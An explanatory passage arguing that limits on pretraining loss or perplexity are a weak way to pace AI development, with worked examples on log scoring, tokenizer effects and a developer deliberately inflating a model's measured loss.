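GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but third best on the index. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the index and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, with little change in loss.

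Even without reinforcement learning, a model that predicts better may not succeed more often. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions by picking the answer they consider more likely.

| | Probability given to the right answer | Correct answers | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0.6 on all ten questions | 10 | 0.51 |
| Confident model | 0.99 on nine questions, 0.4 on one | 9 | 0.10 |

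The confident model has a much better log score because most of its probabilities are close to 1, but the cautious model gets more answers right because its probabilities are always on the correct side of 0.5. The cautious model would score higher on a test that marks only the final answer, while pretraining would select the confident one.

Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average penalty per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total penalty of 120, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their averages are 0.92 and 0.75. That is about the same as the difference between GPT-4 and the model that produced the mathematical results. Developers could avoid this problem by dividing the total penalty by the number of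 words or characters, but they would still need to test their models on the same text.

A developer could also make a capable model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. A user would hardly notice the difference, but the model's average penalty would rise by about 0.07 if it gave a probability of one in a million to every token containing a Z and one token in 200 contained one.

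Larsen and colleagues still think limits on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI development. Kaplan also considers loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But if loss were the only thing limited, Lorica explains, developers who had reached the limit would have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could keep making their models more successful at tasks without making them better at predicting text.
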